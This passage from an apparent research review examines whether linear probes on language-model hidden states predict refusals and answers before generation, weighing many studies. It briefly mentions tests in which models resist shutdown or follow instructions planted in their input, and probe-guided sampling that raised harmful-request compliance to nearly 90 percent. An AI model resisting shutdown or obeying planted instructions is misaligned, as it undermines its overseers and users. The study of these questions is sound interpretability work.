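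Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found a similar pattern with 876 harmful prompts and four models. Larsen sampled each prompt with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At a temperature of 1, the label changed between seeds for 13 to 24 percent of prompts. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label, and the unstable prompts were concentrated in certain subjects. For Llama-3.1-8B, 89 percent of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. Most prompts had a nearly certain outcome and a smaller group fell in between, which is closer to population B than to population A.

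### Greedy decoding and fixed seeds

Under greedy decoding, every prompt has a $p$ of 0 or 1, so every outcome is settled before the response begins. This is true even if the deciding token has a probability of 50.1 percent and the alternative has 49.9. Greedy outcomes are fixed because of the decoder's rule, so the fact that they are fixed is not evidence about the model.

The same problem arises when researchers look for the moment of decision by cutting a greedy response short and letting the model continue. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, prove that this can't work if the continuation is also greedy. At the cut, the model receives the same text as before, so the same token has the highest score and is added again, and this repeats for every later token. Every cut therefore leads to the original answer, including a cut before the first word.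 Zhang and colleagues instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers at each point, which can vary even along a greedy response.

A prompt can fix a greedy outcome that depends on hundreds of later steps, and a linear probe might not be able to read that outcome at the start. Similarly, a calculator's answer to 3,847 × 2,961 is fixed as soon as someone enters the numbers, but the calculator doesn't contain the product until it has done the multiplication. If a simple probe does predict the outcome, something in the model's state correlates with it and is easy to extract. That is an empirical finding about the model, but it doesn't show how stable the outcome is.

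Greedy outcomes aren't completely fixed either. In Larsen's experiment, 5 to 12 percent of prompts got different labels across seeds even at a temperature of 0. Some of these changes probably came from rounding differences and others from inconsistent judging. Larsen traces at least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen2.5-7B to the judge alone. The same noise also contributes to the changes at higher temperatures.

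A fixed random seed has a similar effect to greedy decoding. The seed determines the random numbers the decoder uses, so a given prompt and seed lead to one response, again apart from rounding. Suppose the probability of a call is 0.73, and the decoder makes the call whenever its next random number, between 0 and 1, is below 0.73. A seed that produces 0.31 leads to a call, and one that produces 0.85 does not.

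Someone who knew both the prompt and the seed could work out the result in advance. But the seed isn't part of the prompt-final state, which is the same whether or not the seed is fixed. The model can't have taken the random number into account, and the probe's ceiling over many seeds is still 73 percent. Fixing the seed is useful because it lets a researcher change something about the model while keeping the random draws the same, so that luck explains less of any change in the response.

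### Mixed outcomes in reasoning models

The refusal experiments above mostly used models that answer without reasoning first. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled repeatedly from four open models that write a chain of thought: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B.

They tested six behaviours, each with two possible outcomes. In three, the model answered multiple-choice questions and could prefer a smaller immediate reward to a larger later one, choose personal wealth over another good, or resist being shut down. In the other three, it wrote free-form responses and could comply with or refuse a harmful request, follow or ignore an instruction planted in the text it was working on, or side with or against a user whom most readers of an online forum had judged to be in the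 wrong.

Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt at a temperature of 1. Between 23 and 88 percent of prompts produced both outcomes, depending on the model and the behaviour. With the DeepSeek model, most prompts produced both outcomes for each of the six behaviours.

If every prompt in a set had a probability of at least 0.9 one way or the other, we would expect at most 65 percent of them to give mixed results in ten samples. The actual figure was 88 percent, so many prompts were less settled than those in population A. At this temperature, the outcome for those prompts was not fixed before the reasoning began.

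Prompts with ten matching outcomes are harder to interpret. Kortukov and colleagues write that on these the model "effectively decides on its course of action already before reasoning". But the probability of ten matching outcomes is

$$p^{10} + (1-p)^{10}$$

which is 0.60 when $p$ is 0.95 and 0.35 when $p$ is 0.9. So a prompt that leads to the less likely behaviour once in every twenty responses will usually look certain in this test. To rule out a $p$ below 0.99 with 95 percent confidence, a researcher would need about 300 matching responses. The share of mixed prompts is therefore a lower bound on the share whose outcome is open at all, and it would rise with more sampling.

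Kortukov and colleagues then asked whether hidden states carry information about these probabilities. They cut each response at the end of every sentence and sampled new continuations from each cut, ten for most models and thirty for DeepSeek. They labelled the hidden state at each cut with the share of continuations that showed the behaviour. They then trained linear probes on middle-layer states from responses to 100 prompts and tested them on another 100.

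The probes predicted which outcome was more likely with 64 to 91 percent accuracy, and exceeded 70 percent in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. The ceiling described earlier doesn't apply to this kind of accuracy, because a prediction counts as correct if the probe and the label fall on the same side of 0.5. A perfect probe could score 100 percent on population A, even though it would misjudge one response in ten. So an accuracy of 91 percent doesn't mean the probe would be right about 91 percent of individual responses.

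The probes' average error in estimating the probability was typically 0.1 to 0.2 for the free-form behaviours and 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice ones. Some of that error comes from the labels, because each is estimated from ten continuations. When the true probability is 0.5, such an estimate is off by about 0.12 on average, so even a perfect probe would appear to be off by that much. In every case the probes did better than always predicting the average.

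These results support the idea that hidden states contain an estimate of $p$, or information from which a probe can compute one. They are less informative about the state before generation, because the probes use hidden states from the ends of sentences, including sentences in the final answer, when the behaviour may already have appeared in the text. The published accuracy combines all these positions, so it can't be compared directly with the score of a pre-generation probe.

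Kortukov and colleagues separated the two situations in another experiment. They trained a second set of probes only on states from final answers, where the text already shows whether the model has complied, refused or sided with the user. They say these probes use "detection features", while the original probes use "prediction features". The detection probes were much worse than the original probes at predicting behaviour from the chain of thought. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning, and in the final answer the two sets performed about equally well.

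So a direction that detects a refusal in text already written may not help much in predicting one. This matters for steering too, because researchers often build steering vectors from finished answers. The finding doesn't quite prove that the model represents past and future behaviour separately. A probe trained only on final answers might fail in the middle of a chain of thought simply because the hidden states there differ from those in its training data.

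Kortukov and colleagues suggest that prediction features capture the model's intentions, but their results don't require that interpretation. They trained the probes to match a probability, and a state can track the chance of refusal without inclining the model to refuse or making it resist a change of course.

They also used the probes to control the models. At each step, the model proposed ten candidate sentences, a probe scored each one, and the system kept the sentence with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. The DeepSeek model normally complied with 70 percent of the harmful requests. Keeping the sentences that scored lowest for compliance reduced this to 29 percent, and keeping those that scored highest raised it to nearly 90 percent. The model generated every sentence, and the method didn't edit any hidden states. Repeatedly picking the most extreme of ten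 candidates leads to responses that ordinary sampling would seldom produce, so these figures don't estimate $p$. But they do confirm that, for many prompts, the model could generate sentences that led to either outcome.

### Whether a strong tendency is enough

Someone could accept all this and still argue that "decided" should only mean having a strong tendency. We don't demand certainty from people. The traveller with the booked flight has decided to go, even though she may cancel. If a model refuses a request 97 times in 100, it seems pedantic to insist that it hasn't decided because of the other three. The 97 percent refusal rate may also be the only fact that matters to someone who has to predict the model's behaviour or keep it safe.

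Using "decided" this way is fine if the speaker gives the probability and the decoder settings. In the two-token example, the model would count as having decided at a temperature of 0.5 but perhaps not at 2, even though nothing inside it has changed. A defender could avoid this by always using a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's scores unchanged. The claim would then be clear and testable, but it would need evidence from resampling, because a probe can be 90 percent accurate even if no outcome reaches a probability of 97 percent on any prompt.

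The weaker meaning doesn't support the usual conclusion that the model decides first and reasons afterwards. A good student asked to multiply 17 by 24 on paper may have a 97 percent chance of writing 408, and a teacher who knew her could predict this before she started. But she gets the answer by working it out, and if the teacher took the paper away after the first line, she might have no answer to give. Similarly, a model's probability of refusing could be high at the end of the prompt because its reasoning nearly always leads to a refusal.

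## Whether a probe reads the model's choice or the prompt

A probe can estimate the probability of an outcome by detecting something about the prompt. After a model processes a harmful request, its hidden state contains information about the harm, which also makes a refusal more likely. A probe that detects harm will therefore predict refusals, whether or not anything in the state represents refusing. Similarly, a hard maths problem makes a wrong answer more likely, and a missing tool makes a tool call less likely. The probe that gave "play baby Shark" a low score may only have detected that none of the available tools could play a song.

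### A harm detector that predicts refusals

Researchers often look for a refusal direction using prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) follows a common method, taking the difference between the model's average state at the end of 450 harmful prompts and its average state at the end of 450 harmless ones. The labels describe the prompts, and the method doesn't use the model's responses.

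Suppose a model, under greedy decoding, refuses 441 of the harmful prompts and 9 of the harmless ones. These numbers and those in the table below are invented. A probe that detects only whether a prompt is harmful, and does so perfectly, will correctly predict whether the model refuses on 882 of the 900 prompts, or 98 percent.

Suppose we apply the same probe to 200 borderline prompts. Half are harmless but sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. The other half are harmful but sound innocent, such as a request for a friendly message that would get a pensioner to share a password. The model refuses 30 of the harmless prompts and 40 of the harmful ones. Because the probe detects harm, it predicts a refusal for every harmful prompt and an answer for every harmless one. It is therefore right on 40 harmful prompts and 70 harmless ones, which is 110 out of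 200, or 55 percent.

| What the probe detects | Accuracy on clear prompts | Accuracy on borderline prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 98% | 55% |
| Dangerous-sounding words | 98% | 45% |
| How this model will respond | 100% | 100% |
| Nothing (it always predicts an answer) | 50% | 65% |

The second row is based on the assumption that every clearly harmful prompt sounds dangerous and no clearly harmless prompt does. Real probes make mistakes, so a score of 98 percent on clear prompts could come from a probe in any of the first three rows. On the borderline prompts, both the harm detector and the word detector do worse than a probe that ignores its input.

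A poor score on borderline prompts wouldn't show that the hidden state lacks information about the response. Harm and refusal usually coincide in clear prompts, so a probe trained on those may have learned a direction that tracks harm instead of refusal. A fairer test would be to train a new probe on some of the borderline prompts, labelled with the model's actual responses, and test it on the rest.

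The near-perfect refusal probes of Howard and colleagues, described above, also used a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, so much of their success could come from detecting harm.

### What a hidden state can add to the prompt

It is tempting to ask whether a probe's information comes from the prompt or from the model. But both go into the prompt-final state, which can't hold any information about the outcome that the prompt and the model's weights lack. For a single model with fixed weights, in the notation of information theory,

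$$I(H;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $X$ is the prompt, $H$ is the prompt-final state, $Y$ is the outcome, and $I$ measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An ideal text classifier that had seen enough of the model's responses could match any pre-generation probe. When a probe beats a real text classifier, the reason is that the hidden state makes the relevant information easier to extract.

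A better question is whether the state encodes how this particular model will respond. A request is equally harmful whichever model reads it, but one model may refuse it while another answers. Suppose we keep only the prompts that one model refuses and another answers. A harm detector makes the same prediction for both models, so it is right about exactly one of them each time, and its accuracies for the two models must add up to 100 percent. Probes that read each model's own state could do well on both. (So could two text classifiers, each trained on one model's responses, but they would then have learned something about the models.)

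### Comparisons with chance

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained probes for six outcomes on the chat and base versions of four open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The outcomes were:

- the length of the response
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- the animal that the model introduces into a story
- the answer to a multiple-choice question, after a short explanation
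- whether the answer to a hard exam question is correct
- whether the model's verdict on a factual statement is correct

Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding and left out responses that revealed the outcome immediately, such as stories with an animal in the first two words. For the chat models, predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones. The probes also beat chance on the other four outcomes, and usually still did on a dataset that wasn't used in training. They conclude that models plan at least part of the response as soon as they have processed the prompt.

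Random guessing is a weak baseline for that conclusion. Most people could guess that a question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem will get a longer answer than one about the capital of France, or that a story set at a pond will probably feature a frog. Testing on a second dataset doesn't solve this, because a pond suggests a frog in that dataset too. Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own responses, and these estimates were much worse than the probes' predictions. This suggests that the models can't report the length well, but a text classifier might still have predicted it from the prompt.

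The probe training data also included states from partly written responses, cut off a few tokens before the outcome appeared, so the scores may not reflect only the state at the end of the prompt. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the states they probed influence the response.

Ashok and May tested Llama-3.1-8B on 27 datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, topics, toxicity and fact-checking. Their probe makes a prediction only when its confidence passes a threshold, which they set on separate examples so that about 90 percent of its predictions should be right. When it did, they used its answer and skipped the model's reasoning. This reduced the computation needed to run the model by 65 percent on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points.

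They also told the model to refuse malicious requests and questions with no known answer, and tried to predict with a probe when it would refuse. The probe made confident predictions for about 83 percent of a set of malicious and benign requests, but for only 44 and 15 percent of two sets that mixed answerable and unanswerable questions. More than 90 percent of its confident predictions were correct.

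Other outcomes were harder to predict. For failures to follow a required data format, the probe was confident about little more than 8 percent of cases on two datasets and none on a third. For low-confidence answers, the figure was typically around 4 percent. Accuracy fell slightly as responses got longer (correlation about −0.06). The probes were close to random at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

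In many of the 27 datasets, the model's answer follows from the text. A glowing film review will nearly always lead the model to answer "positive", so a probe that detects praise will predict that answer. Format failures are better evidence about the model, because nothing obvious in a question shows that Llama will answer it in a broken format. But the probes were rarely confident about format failures.

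One of Ashok and May's results suggests that some probes were detecting the correct answer. When they used the probes' predictions in place of the model's answers, average accuracy rose slightly. The probes tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model got wrong. If there are only two options, a probe that disagrees with a wrong answer must have picked the correct one. But the model may also have been close to undecided on those questions.

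### A text classifier as the baseline

In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solve maths problems step by step at a temperature of 0. They used a small neural network to try to predict from the prompt-final state whether each answer would be correct. For comparison, they gave the same task to a text classifier, BERT, a much smaller and older language model that saw only the text of the prompt. Half the answers in each test set were correct, so guessing would score 50 percent.

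| Model and problem set | BERT | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra word problems | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| Llama, olympiad problems | 69.1% | 76.4% |
| Llama, Chinese school exams | 66.2% | 69.1% |
| Mistral, algebra word problems | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| Mistral, olympiad problems | 68.8% | 71.8% |
| Mistral, Chinese school exams | 65.5% | 67.1% |

The probe did better than BERT in all six comparisons. But with 1,000 problems in each test set, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. In five of the six comparisons, BERT's improvement over guessing was at least two-thirds of the probe's.

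BERT is also bad at maths. It may detect that a problem is long or mentions geometry, but it is poor at estimating how difficult the solution is, and Llama's hidden state may simply contain a better estimate. In transfer tests in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a classifier using only four measures of a problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every hidden-state probe applied before the answer.

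### Prompts on which harm and refusal disagree

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a real counterpart to the borderline test from the invented example. They looked at harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that models refused. They examined hidden states at the last token of the user's message and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes slightly later because chat software adds a few fixed markers after the message. Both positions can draw on the entire request.

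Zhao and colleagues located two clusters of states, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the mismatched requests, meaning harmful ones that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the message, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to the requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused also switched clusters between the two positions. The state at the end of the prompt therefore grouped requests by the model's response, which a pure harm detector wouldn't do.

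At the end of the message, requests were grouped by actual harm, even though any dangerous-sounding words were already available to the model. This makes those words less likely to explain why refused harmless requests resembled refused harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that models refused far fewer harmful requests without the markers after the message, which fits the idea that something relevant to refusal forms at those markers.

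A longer post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an objection to its own result. The prompt-final state may still represent harm, and the model may have misjudged whether the request is harmful. If the model mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, its state would be close to those for harmless requests, and the model would answer it.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues described a request to the model and asked whether it could cause harm. They told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise, so that recognizing harm would lead to a word of agreement. They took one direction from the end of the message, where states were grouped by harm, and another from the end of the prompt, where they were grouped by refusal. Adding the harm direction to the states of a harmless request changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally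 left it at "No". If the refusal direction had represented a judgement of harm, it should also have pushed the reply towards "Certainly". They also report that the two directions are nearly at right angles in Llama-2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 would mean they were the same.

This is good evidence that the prompt-final state contains more than the harmfulness of the request, but weaker evidence about what else it contains. "No" is a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might represent only the words that refusals tend to start with. The clusters also describe groups of prompts, so we can't tell from them how accurately a probe could predict the response to a single borderline request.

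### Questions of the same kind

Researchers can also hold the prompt feature fixed and see whether a probe still works. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this with 784 factual questions. When a small model doesn't know an answer, it may say so or make one up, and Kazei wanted to predict which. All 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. A probe that detected recent dates could therefore largely separate the refusals from the made-up answers.

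Kazei trained four classifiers on features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and category, and compared the probe with the best of them. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points more accurate for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the margin was 2.2 points, within the noise. When Kazei used only questions about recent events, Qwen's margin was 9.6 points, so the probe wasn't relying on the difference between old and recent events. For predicting whether Qwen's answers would be correct, the hidden state added 3 points at most.

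The three models also behaved differently on the same questions. Of the questions about recent events that each model failed to answer correctly, Llama refused 97.5 percent and Qwen only about a third. This may explain Llama's small margin. If a model refuses nearly every question in a category, a text classifier can predict the refusals from the category, which leaves little for a probe to add. A small margin over a text classifier therefore doesn't show that the hidden state lacks information about the response.

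A probe's large margin over a text classifier can also mislead if the classifier is simple. *Structured but Silent* (2026) includes a test with 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong kind of task. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B were right 79 percent of the time about which capabilities a request called for, while three text classifiers, based on words, short phrases and sentence embeddings, were right about 62 percent of the time. But the capabilities a request calls for don't depend on what Llama goes on to do, so a probe can beat simple text classifiers by 17 points just by reading the prompt better.

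A more demanding control is to fine-tune another capable language model to predict the first model's responses from the prompt, or to train a second probe on that other model's hidden states. If the second probe predicts the first model's refusals as well as the original probe does, the original may be detecting something in the prompt that any capable model could detect.

### Random labels

A probe might also succeed by relying on something incidental. Researchers can check for this by training an identical probe on altered labels, a method that John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies it to probes that predict success from hidden states at different positions in a chain of thought. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could do well just by detecting which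 position a state came from.

One control shuffles the labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labelled as successes. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, so they were detecting more than the position.

Shuffling the refusal labels across all prompts wouldn't control for harmfulness. It would break the link between refusal and harm, so a probe that detects only harm would easily outperform one trained on the shuffled labels. A better control would shuffle the labels separately within the harmful prompts and within the harmless ones. A probe trained on those labels could learn only how often the model refuses each kind of prompt, so any advantage of the real probe would have to come from telling apart prompts of the same kind.

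### Two answers to the same question

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, combined several of these controls. The model was Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. It answered artificial logic questions with "True", "False" or "Unknown" after some reasoning. Kirin trained a probe on the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each response to predict whether the final answer would be correct, leaving out responses that stated an answer within those tokens.

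The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities the model had assigned to its own tokens. Kirin then tested whether difficulty could explain the gap, using 1,164 new questions. With six facts about the question added, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof, the baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement included zero. DeBERTa, a text model that Kirin fine-tuned on the same prompts and opening tokens, scored 0.701. So across questions, the hidden states didn't outperform every predictor based on the text. Adding just the hidden state at the end of the prompt to the facts about the question raised the score by only 0.026, which was also compatible with no improvement.

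Kirin next compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, to hold difficulty constant. The probe gave the correct answer a higher score in 74 percent of 73 pairs. A pre-generation probe would score 50 percent on such pairs, so the difference between the two answers must have arisen after sampling began.

Much of the probe's signal was visible in the text, since DeBERTa scored 72 percent on the same pairs. The probe also seems to have relied on which response stated its answer first. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, it was right 76 percent of the time when the incorrect response stated its answer first, but only 52 percent otherwise. On a set of school maths problems, it scored 53 percent when comparing responses to the same question, which is consistent with guessing.

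Kirin also trained a probe to predict which of the three options the model would choose. On 155 responses that ended in a wrong answer, this probe picked the model's choice 17 percent of the time and the correct option 70 percent of the time. It had apparently learned to detect the correct answer. Because about 88 percent of the model's readable answers were correct, a test on all the responses could have made the probe look like a good predictor of the model's choice.

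## Whether a probe reads the final outcome or the next words

The model computes its scores for the first response token from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, so by the top layer that state must contain whatever makes some first words likelier than others. If those words usually reveal the outcome, a probe can predict the outcome by detecting which first words are likely, even if nothing in the state represents how the response will end. The same problem arises within a chain of thought. Just before a model writes the "B" in "it could be B", its hidden state must make "B" likely, whether or not B will be its answer.

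### Refusals that start with an apology

Refusals often begin with the same few words. When Howard and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 harmful prompts under greedy decoding, 87 of its 91 refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". Across all seven models, only 31 of 8,512 refusals opened as if the model would comply and then declined. Their near-perfect refusal probes might therefore have detected the upcoming opening words rather than the final outcome.

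Howard and colleagues argue that the refusal comes before its wording. They used a lens to follow the word "sorry" through the model's 28 layers in 17 refusals. The word became the most likely next word only at layer 22 or 23. But the lens read the state just before "sorry", a couple of tokens into the response, while the probe read layer 22 at the end of the prompt. So the comparison doesn't show that a single state represented refusal first and the words later, and Howard and colleagues say it doesn't locate a causal decision point.

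Qwen2.5-7B's tendency to refuse doesn't depend on one particular wording, though. The researchers also sampled its responses to harmful prompts that it had refused under greedy decoding. When they raised the temperature from 1 to 2, the share of refusals with standard openings fell from 76 to 51 percent, but coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3 to 6.2 percent of all samples. Even so, a probe trained on greedy responses could still score well by detecting the usual apology.

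Kazei examined what such a probe detects by passing its direction through the model's output step to see which tokens the direction favours. The refusals in that study are admissions of ignorance, which Qwen3-1.7B nearly always begins with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The top ten tokens were all versions of "as", and the eleventh was "there", the second most common way for a refusal to start. In a sample of 60 responses, all 30 refusals began with a typical refusal opening, but so did 3 of the 30 made-up answers. The first token alone was therefore enough to classify 57 of the 60 correctly, or 95 percent. The probe was about 89 percent accurate, which it could have achieved by detecting only the first word.

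Kazei then added the probe's direction to the hidden state at the end of the prompt for questions that the model had answered wrongly. A push about as large as the state itself made 97 percent of the responses open like refusals, but only 30 percent were refusals. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, for example, the model began "As of 2024" and then named the wrong person. Forcing the response to begin with "As", without changing any hidden state, produced refusals to 37 percent of the same 30 questions, so the push may have worked entirely by changing the first word. A strong push away from the refusal opening turned 77 percent of refusals into wrong answers, so the opening clearly influences whether the model refuses, even though it doesn't determine it.

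### When the first word gives nothing away

Some reasoning models start almost every response in the same way. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled responses to harmful requests from two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Most began with "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. A probe that detected only this word would be useless for predicting refusals. (The word still matters: forcing the 8-billion-parameter model to start with "Safety" instead reduced its rate of harmful responses from 37 to 4 percent.)

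Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, predicted final refusals from the hidden state at the first reasoning token, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95. The token itself gave almost no information about refusal, so the probe was not simply reading the word already written. It could still have been reading the words about to follow rather than the final outcome.

A probe may also detect different things at different positions. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on refusals of harmful requests and on ordinary chat responses. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's refusal score stayed high through the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. They conclude that these models intend to refuse and then suppress the intention. But given its training data, the probe might have detected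 harm during the reasoning and the first words of a compliant answer at the end.

### Two probes at one position

To tell whether a probe reads the final outcome or the next words, researchers need positions in the text where the two differ. Han and colleagues created such positions with DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which a chain of rules singles out one of several candidates. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so no surface feature marks the answer. The model reasons in writing and ends with a line giving its answer.

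Suppose a model must choose among Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eve. The answer is Cleo, and the model is about to write that a rule excludes Ben. Han and colleagues take the hidden state just before "Ben" and train two probes of the same kind on such states. One predicts the candidate the model will name next (Ben), and the other predicts the final answer (Cleo). The researchers use only correct responses, and from each one they take only the state before the first mention of a wrong candidate, provided the right one hasn't yet appeared in the reasoning.

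With $K$ candidates, a probe that guesses the final answer at random is right with probability $1/K$. The imminent mention needs a stricter baseline, because it is always a wrong candidate. A probe that had learned only to exclude the right answer could choose among the other $K-1$ and be right with probability $1/(K-1)$. The emission gap compares how far each probe exceeds its own baseline:

$$\Delta = \left(\text{Acc}_{\text{next}} - \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{K-1}\right]\right) - \left(\text{Acc}_{\text{final}} - \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{K}\right]\right)$$

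| Model and task | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 51.1 points |

The figures are medians over three training runs, so the gaps don't always match the other columns exactly. The last row, from a public set of ordering puzzles, is weaker evidence. Only 61 responses met the strict condition, so Han and colleagues also used positions after the model had named the right answer.

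At the end of the prompt, the probe predicted Qwen3.5-4B's final answer on DecisionDepth with 17.8 percent accuracy, against a chance level of 18.0 percent. Its accuracy was still at chance halfway through the reasoning, and was 18.2 percent sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion. Accuracy then rose to 39.3 percent four tokens before the answer and 85.7 percent one token before, but fell to 38.9 percent two tokens after it. If the probe had been detecting a lasting decision, we wouldn't expect its accuracy to fall so soon after the model wrote the answer.

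In this experiment, the final-answer probe failed to find the answer, but it did not pick out the wrong candidates instead. That risk is greater in studies that test a probe where the next candidate and the final answer are usually the same, because the probe could then score well on "the answer" by detecting only the next mention.

### Could the probes have missed the answer?

A probe can miss a signal because it isn't sensitive enough. To check this, Han and colleagues planted a signal by adding a vector for the right candidate to each hidden state and retraining the final-answer probe. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe's accuracy was 97.5 percent with the vector at full strength, 31.7 percent at a tenth of that strength and 24.9 percent at a thirtieth. Its accuracy on the unmodified states was 22.1 percent, so any natural signal of this form was weaker than about a thirtieth of full strength.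 For Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding estimate is between a thirtieth and a tenth. On the ordering puzzles, the probe couldn't detect the planted signal at a tenth of full strength, so the check supports only the DecisionDepth results.

They also tried larger probes, with up to 6.3 million parameters, on states from before the reasoning. These probes memorized the training data. Their accuracy on the training examples rose from 30 to 96 percent, but their accuracy on new examples never exceeded 19.3 percent.

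Neither check rules out that the model encoded an answer in some other way. But Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour also suggests that it had no answer to encode. When it had to answer without reasoning, it was right 17.8 percent of the time, which is chance, compared with 51.1 percent when it reasoned first.

### A model whose final answer was easier to read

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they gave Qwen3-8B four-option questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and let it reason first. This time their probes combined the hidden states from all the reasoning so far. They applied the probes wherever the next option letter the model wrote within 64 tokens differed from its final choice. Over 467 questions, the next-mention probe beat a baseline that always guesses the most common letter by 23.0 percentage points, while the final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8.

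The probe could read the final answer even before the model had mentioned any option letter, by a margin of 40.2 points. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8 percent of the time and the correct one only 11.5 percent. So this probe had not simply learned to solve the questions, whereas Kirin's probe seems to have done so.

The probe was also not just repeating the last letter in the text, since that strategy would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) includes a similar check on a readout that gave "walk" as a model's answer when the alternative was "drive". The readout still gave "walk" in five of the eight cases where inserted text contained a form of "drive" but not "walk". However, when only one of the words appeared nearby, the readout tended to match it, doing so 12 times out of 13 for "walk"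 and 3 out of 6 for "drive".

The two margins for Qwen3-8B aren't directly comparable, because the next mention can change during a response while the final answer stays fixed. A predictor that had to name one letter per question could get at most 57.7 percent of the next mentions right, even with hindsight. The final answer still has the larger margin when each is measured as a share of the possible improvement, at 87 percent compared with 32 percent for the next mention.

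This is good evidence that a probe can detect a model's final answer while the model is about to name something else, but much weaker evidence that the model decided before it began its response. All the positions are inside the reasoning, and a model can discuss the content of an option, or even settle on it, without writing its letter. Han and colleagues separately tested a simpler probe at the end of MMLU prompts, and it identified the eventual answer only 26.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Other researchers, however, have read answers to easy questions early in the reasoning.

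### What could explain the reversal

The two experiments differ in the model, the task, the positions, the type of probe and whether the model's thinking mode was on. Han and colleagues tried to separate some of these factors by testing both Qwen models on both tasks with the same type of probe, but the next-mention probes didn't train properly on DecisionDepth. Only 2 of the 12 probes for Qwen3.5-4B reduced their error on the training data, and the probes for Qwen3-8B ended up performing about as well as random guessing.

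A failed probe doesn't show that these hidden states lacked the next mention. The simpler probe had read it from Qwen3.5-4B with 96.6 percent accuracy on the same kind of puzzle, although with thinking mode off. A probe may fail because it is the wrong type for the data or because its training went wrong. A failure to find the final answer could have the same causes, which is why the planted signals are useful.

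The remaining combination, Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, produced results only after Han and colleagues relaxed a rule about failed training checks. The final answer was again easier to read than the next mention, by 35.6 points at the more reliable of two layers. The same model had shown the opposite pattern on DecisionDepth, so the choice of model probably isn't the whole explanation. But the task and the probe had changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

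An earlier experiment suggests that the task matters. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used one type of probe on 12 tasks. In the Parity task, a model reads a string of digits and works out whether a particular digit appears an even or odd number of times. Right after Qwen3-32B had counted the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the final answer a probability of 0.51, about the same as a coin flip. After the last digit, the probability was 0.94. For a smaller model that Xu and colleagues had trained on these tasks, it rose from 0.51 to 0.97. In a task about paths through a network, the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

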